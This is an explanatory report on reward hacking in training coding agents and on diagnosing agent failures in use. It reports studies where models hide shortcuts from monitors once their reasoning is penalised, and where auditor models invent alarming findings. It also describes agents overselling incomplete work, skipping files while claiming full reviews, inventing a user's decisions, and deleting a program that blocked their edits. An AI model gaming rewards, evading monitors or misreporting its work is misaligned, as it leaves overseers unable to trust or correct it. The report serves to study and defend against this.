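3. Have a reviewing agent read them and look for new shortcuts.
4. Add the shortcuts that recur to the pattern set, and resume training.

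The team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The team called a passing attempt "hacked" if the monitor flagged it and "clean" if it didn't. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the team's averages.

| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts flagged | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
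| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Unflagged attempts that passed | 65% | 61% |

The total pass rate fell by almost 8 points, so a developer who looked only at test results would have thought the monitor made the model worse. Clean passes rose because the monitored model had many more unflagged attempts, while the success rate of those attempts didn't improve. The unmonitored model may have taken shortcuts mainly on hard tasks, which would leave easier ones among its unflagged attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that the monitored model was a weaker programmer. The difference in clean pass rate depends on when training stops, because the unmonitored model's rate dropped sharply late in the run.

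A bigger problem is that the monitor that penalised the model also defines "clean". A model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by finding shortcuts that match no pattern, and the table would look the same in both cases. The reviewing agent should catch some of the new shortcuts, but it will miss any that it mistakes for honest work. The monitor can also flag honest work as hacking. For example, it might flag an agent that opens a GitHub page to read documentation, which would make the unmonitored model look worse than it was.

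Two independent checks would settle most of the doubt. First, both finished models could be run on new tasks in a sealed environment, without access to the network, later versions of the code or the tests. If the monitored model had passed without shortcuts, its pass rate should improve relative to the other model's, because only the other model would lose its shortcuts. Second, people who didn't help design the patterns could read a random sample of passes, without knowing which model produced them or whether the monitor flagged them. If they read 300 clean passes from the monitored model and found no hacks, the true share would probably be below about 1%. The sealed run would reveal dependence on leaked fixes, and the readers could also spot code that exploits a weak test.

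### Why penalising written reasoning can backfire

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes state in it that they are about to cheat. One possible remedy is to penalise such statements. Suppose that passing the retry task's tests gives a reward of 1 and any mention of a shortcut subtracts 0.5. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and the shortcut always passes.

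| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Works honestly | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work earn more reward than an admitted shortcut, as the developer intended. But a shortcut the model doesn't admit still earns the most, so training encourages the model to keep cheating and stop admitting it.

Google saw this happen by accident in a small training run, not part of any production model, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention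 rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. So the 61% reflects how the model wrote about its hacks much more than how often it admitted to them. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the training process, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in discussion, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which could have happened anyway.

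Anthropic's training, like Google's, has put pressure on its models' written reasoning. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that grading had done this "quite a lot". Even a penalty that isn't aimed at hacking can have a similar effect. In the study of open models above, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model led to models that cheated while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. This may be because honest-sounding reasoning is closer to what the original model would have written.

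The Qwen monitor largely avoids the problem because it checks the agent's actions. It penalizes an agent for opening the merged retry module, whether or not the agent mentions the module in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find new shortcuts, as long as nothing they find there directly lowers the reward. So if the reviewing agent finds a shortcut by reading an admission, the pattern added to the set should describe the commands involved, not the wording of the admission.

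### Learning from hacks without penalising them

Penalizing a model's actions can also teach it to hide its hacks, since an undetected hack still earns the full reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite earlier work in which models learned hacks too subtle for a judge to notice, or fooled a judge by impersonating it. Their method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses a monitor to decide which part of the model learns from each attempt.

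The developers add two small sets of parameters to the model, one to keep and one to discard. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the discard set. After training, the developers delete that set, which removes what the model learned from the flagged attempts. Flagged and unflagged hacks receive the same reward, so the model gets no extra reward for hiding a hack from the monitor.

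Hu and colleagues found that deleting the discard set could also prevent hacks that the monitor couldn't detect. This is probably because similar hacks depend on the same learned tendency, and once the discard set supplies it, training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it. A hack that has little in common with the flagged ones could still remain in the model. So far, they have tried GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors.

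*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that works without detecting hacks. During training, it penalises changes in how the model predicts the text of the task description, but not changes in the model's answers. The idea is that if the model still interprets "add a retry module" as it did before training, it is less likely to treat it as "make the tests pass". On three tasks, the method kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training.

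### Whether the verifier must keep changing

The Qwen team's experiments partly support its claim that no fixed reward stays reliable. When tests alone set the reward, the model's pass rate could stay high while its clean pass rate collapsed. The team's static judges of web pages also became unreliable during training.

These results don't show that every fixed reward must fail. They also don't show that updating the monitor was necessary, because the team compared an updated monitor only with no monitor. Testing that would require a third run that keeps the first pattern set throughout, with independent readers judging all three runs. If that run did as well as the one with the updated monitor, most of the benefit would have come from having a monitor at all. The GRAFT results also suggest that a weak monitor can remain useful when the model has no reason to evade it.

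For large training runs on open-ended software, regular monitor updates are still the sensible default, because a missed shortcut can spread quickly and reviewing trajectories takes relatively little effort. But updates make progress harder to measure. If the share of flagged attempts rises from 1% to 3% after an update, the model may be hacking more or the new monitor may be catching more. Running the new monitor on saved trajectories from earlier in training would distinguish these two explanations.

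Rebuilding the verifier may also fail to stop a model from trying to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores highly, so training has nothing to correct. When the shop's developer adds a check for double charges, such a model will stop charging twice wherever it expects the check, and it will look as if it cares about customers. They also expect further training to make models rely more on predicting the grader, because that strategy scores well in many environments. If so, adding new tasks and graders could remove individual tricks while strengthening the general habit. The contrastive-belief method could test this by comparing models before and after each new verifier. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait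 more common.

Each new verifier also needs checking, and one trained with rewards can game them too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it first for how worrying its findings were, and then for identifying a behaviour they had planted, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and it needed practice on models with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare. With both changes, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

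The judge in that experiment was a model, but Rosu and Wang knew which models had hidden behaviours because they had planted them. A developer can test a new monitor in the same way. For the retry task, engineers could record some runs where they told the agent to copy the merged module, and others where the agent solved the task without access to it. Every new version of the monitor would have to flag the first group and pass the second. The engineers should withhold some of these runs from whoever writes the monitor's patterns, because a monitor tuned on all of them could end up matching those particular runs without getting better at detecting copied work.

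## Finding which step failed when an agent is in use

Engineers can test a monitor on runs where they already know whether the agent cheated, but a shop that has just charged a customer twice knows only that something went wrong. The owner may have left out a requirement, the agent may have ignored a rule, or the tests may have missed the fault, and each needs a different fix. Records of real work show which failures are common, but often not what caused a particular one.

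### What users object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories. About 60% were in code editors such as Cursor and the rest at the command line, with agents such as Claude Code. A language model read each session and recorded every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, with quotations as evidence. A second pass removed records that the quotations didn't support, including cases where the model disapproved of the agent but the developer hadn't complained. This left 16,118 of 29,896 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% genuine.

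The model then labelled each episode. Some episodes have more than one label, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
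| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. One developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling instead of numbered pages. In 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the developer, the request had left out something important.

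The cause labels are less useful than the table. The most common one, failing to follow a clear instruction (36.49%), mostly restates the symptom, because it doesn't show whether the agent lost track of the rule, met a conflicting one or prioritized finishing the task. In another 26.85% of episodes, the model couldn't determine a cause. That share was about half among episodes with faulty code, and also among those with inaccurate reports.

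In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. These figures are rough, because the model matched the experts' severity labels only 64% of the time. When the conversation showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it after an objection in 91.49% of cases and without one in 2.99%. The method exaggerates this contrast, because it doesn't count a mistake as an episode if the agent corrects it before anyone complains.

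Command-line agents broke constraints more often than agents in editors, and the damage they did reached outside systems more often (7.82% of damaging episodes, against 1.60% in editors). Command-line and editor users also used different agents for different tasks, so the interface may not explain these differences. Over time, complaints per message fell. Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of those complaints, but they didn't necessarily become more frequent.

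All these percentages are based on developers' complaints, so they omit bugs that developers fix without mentioning them and faults that surface only later. Faulty code is therefore probably more common than the table suggests.

### When the agent's report is wrong

A user who wants to know what went wrong often starts with the agent's own report, so its accuracy matters for diagnosis. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim went beyond the agent's own records or contradicted them.

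Agents make many such claims after doing real work. In one case that a user challenged, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. Dealing with a challenged report took a median of three further messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded agent time.

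In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) used a judge model to check 8,600 sessions for two behaviours. Overselling means giving the user a false picture of how complete or well tested the work is. Monitor evasion means weakening a review or test without permission. Zhang looked for severe cases, in which the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences.

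To detect overselling, the judge listed the agent's claims and looked for evidence of each in the transcript. According to the fuller version of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a claim counted as overselling if the evidence contradicted it or if the agent claimed a check it had never made. A caveat excused the agent only if it named the specific gap, so "let me know if you hit issues" didn't cover tests the agent hadn't run.

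In one severe case, the tool for asking the user questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. The agent made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file for later agents to follow. In another, a program blocked an agent from editing the code directly, and the agent deleted the program's trigger. Checks like those ContextCov generates are reliable only if the agent can't change them.

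In SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions, 1.9% of sessions involved severe monitor evasion and 1.8% involved severe overselling. The rates were 0.0% and 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions, which made up the rest of the sample. The often-quoted 2% therefore applies to the SWE-chat sessions, not to all 8,600. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit review rules that the agent could break.

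The rates don't conflict, because 22.58% is a share of complaints, 37.24% is the share of reports with any unsupported claim, and 2% is the share of sessions with a severe case. But the three studies aren't independent. SWE-chat supplied all of Yang and colleagues' reports, more than half of Transluce's sessions and 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions. Yang and colleagues also used Tang and colleagues' labels to find the challenged reports they examined, although they sampled the 435 reports separately. Claude models wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated. A peculiarity of those models, or of developers who agree to publish their sessions, could affect all three results.

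OverclaimBench provides separate evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The team had planted defects in the files. Every collection fitted within the models' context limits. A file counted as opened if the agent or one of its helpers saw at least one line unique to that file.

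| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents skipped files in about two-thirds of runs, and in about four out of five of those runs the report did not reveal this to the user. Requiring agents to delegate work to helper agents increased the number of complete reviews. But for each of the six models tested this way, at least 83% of the incomplete reviews had reports that did not reveal they were incomplete.

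Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't, so the false claims didn't themselves cause the missed defects. They matter because they give the user no reason to check the unread files. The runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of those runs were reviews of mathematical proofs, where defects were especially hard to find.

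These rates would probably be lower in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they designed to be demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

### Measuring the chain from requirement to behaviour

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent gets everything right, which a study of one failure at a time can't show. They asked coding agents to build or improve other agents. In ten tasks, the coding agent built a new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, from a written requirement. In another ten, it added features to an existing agent, and in five it tried to raise an agent's score on a benchmark.

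For the first twenty tasks, the builder could try its work on two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the requirement that the examples left out. A judge model scored the agent's behavior from 0 to 100.

The best builders averaged 19.1 on new agents and 31.6 on added features. Eleven new agents scored at least 90 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. SpecBench found a similar gap between visible and held-out tests. Some builders had fitted their agents to the examples. Others delivered code that looked complete but crashed or ran out of time. Six of the 42 final reports on new agents included a claim that the builder's own records contradicted.

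The benchmark covers most of the chain but not its beginning, because the builder receives the whole requirement in writing. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, which spreads the requirements among 26 simulated colleagues. The two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. A large difference between these figures is unsurprising, because an assignment with many requirements fails if any one of them does.

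AgentSWE's low scores could also have several causes. The models that built the agents included no Claude or GPT-6 models. Within each type of task, every finished agent ran on the same model, whose mistakes could lower the score.

To find out which conditions affected the score, Wang and colleagues changed one at a time on two of the tasks. Providing two example cases instead of none raised the average score by 34 points for the PDF translator and by 29 for an agent that makes slides. Adding two more examples didn't help. Prescribing a design lowered the slide agent's score from 29.6 to 7.4 and made little difference to the translator's.

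They also repeated some builds without changing anything. On one task, the same model in the same harness scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Anyone who had changed the prompt before the third build would probably have credited the prompt for the improvement.

### Changing one step at a time

A team can use the same method to investigate its own failures:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** Restore the project to its state before the work began, and run the same agent with the same instruction several times. Measure the outcome directly, without relying on the agent's report.
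2. **Repair everything at once.** Supply the full specification, correct and enforce the rules, and add the missing tests. If the agent still fails, suspect the model, the harness or the way you measure failure.
3. **Repair one step at a time.** Go back to the original set-up before each new repair. If F₀ is the original failure rate and Fₖ is the rate with only step k repaired, the effect of that repair is F₀ − Fₖ.
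4. **Look for combinations.** If no single repair works but all of them together do, start from the fully repaired version and remove one repair at a time.
5. **Keep the case.** Make the useful repairs permanent and add the failure to the test suite.

More runs make it easier to tell whether a repair works. Suppose three runs without the repair all fail and three runs with it all succeed. If the repair had no effect, three failures among six runs would still all occur in the runs without it one time in 20. Ten runs of each version give much firmer evidence when the effect is large.

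The failure may also have begun in an earlier task. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, ten agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time but 51% in chains of 20, where each request built on the last. When an agent missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. If the project was broken before the task that seems to have failed, the team should go back to the last version that worked.

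Held-out tests can identify a weak test suite, and comparing the agent's report with its trajectory can identify a false report. Both checks examine what the agent has already done and leave the code unchanged, whereas supplying a specification or enforcing a rule changes what the agent does.

| Symptom | Likely step | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| The work fits the request but not the user's need | Stated requirements | Supply the full specification, as in TiGanEval's full condition, and see whether the failure disappears |
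| The evidence was in the project, but the agent didn't use it | Inferring requirements | Point the agent to the evidence without explaining what it means |
| The agent breaks a written rule | Following rules | Confirm that the rule reached the model, then enforce it in code exactly as written |
| The agent follows a rule and the result is wrong | The rule itself | Narrow or remove the rule |
| The work passes the tests but fails in use | Tests that are too weak | Run held-out tests under realistic conditions |
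| The tests keep rejecting good work | Tests that are too strong | Run a correct solution with a different design |
| The report describes work that didn't happen | Reporting | Compare each important claim with the trajectory |
| The agent takes similar shortcuts on unrelated tasks, even with clear rules | Possibly the training reward | Give the same tasks to another model |

The last test gives only a hint, because models differ in much more than their rewards, and a team using an agent usually can't see how the developer trained it.

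### Diagnosing the double charge

Suppose the shop's agent receives the original request, "Add a retry module to pay again". Its instruction file still contains the rule "Retry every network call three times", and its tests use an imitation payment service that never loses a reply. The shop runs each version ten times. It then tests every module on several cases the agent hasn't seen, in which a reply is lost, and counts the charges in the imitation service's records. All the numbers are illustrative.

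| Change to the original set-up | Modules that charge twice |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| All repairs together | 0 of 10 |
| Supply the full specification | 1 of 10 |
| Tell the agent to read the payment logs | 3 of 10 |
| Enforce the existing rules in code | 10 of 10 |
| Limit the retry rule to calls that only read data | 7 of 10 |
| Add a lost-reply test that the agent can run | 2 of 10 |

The agent can build a correct module, since it nearly always does when given the full specification. It could usually have found the missing requirement itself, because telling it to read the logs prevents most of the double charges. In the other three runs, it read the logs but still paid a second time.

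Enforcing the existing rules doesn't help, so disobedience wasn't the problem. This test is informative only if the shop enforces the rules as they stand. If it enforced a new rule such as "look up the first payment", it would also be supplying a missing requirement and couldn't tell which change had helped. The shop should still rewrite the retry rule, which may have contributed, although the difference between nine and seven failures could easily be chance.

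Adding the lost-reply test also prevents most double charges, which shows that the original tests were too weak. In the two remaining runs, the agent may have fitted its code to that one test, which is why the shop measures the outcome with other cases.

Several repairs work, so the failure has no single cause. The owner left out a requirement, the agent didn't look for it, and the tests couldn't detect the mistake. The shop should add the requirement to the specification and keep the new test.

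The trajectories show why nobody noticed. Suppose the agent reported, "Payments now retry safely and all tests pass." The tests did pass, but none of them simulated a lost reply, so the agent had no evidence that retries were safe. It would have been accurate to report that the module passed its tests with the imitation service and that nobody had tested a lost reply. The false assurance gave the owner a reason not to look further, though it didn't cause the double charge.

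### What a person should still read

Nobody can repeat this investigation for every change, and few people will read every trajectory. Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to concentrate on the claims a team relies on when deciding what to accept, merge or deploy. For each claim, reviewers should ask which version of the software it refers to, under what conditions the agent checked it, and which record supports it. In one of their cases, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version.

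Programs can do some of this work. A script can list the files an agent opened and compare them with the files it was supposed to review. Yang and colleagues also built a detector that compares a report's claims with the trajectory. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%. The team had labelled the test reports itself, so the detector may do worse elsewhere.

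A second agent's opinion of the code is much weaker evidence. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents judging whether an implementation was correct were right 53% of the time. Reading the code without running it can also mislead. In AgentSWE, excluding the weakest builder, a judge model gave almost the same average code score to new agents that failed every hidden case (44.2) as to the others (45.8).

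For the retry module, the owner should read the list of payment situations and what the shop should do in each. An engineer should read:

- any change to the tests, the rules or the programs that enforce them, since the agent may have weakened a check;
- the assumptions behind the imitation payment service, including whether it can take money and lose the reply;
- the code that can charge a customer, together with the service's own record of charges from the tests;
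- the part of the trajectory behind any claim that the module is safe or ready to release.
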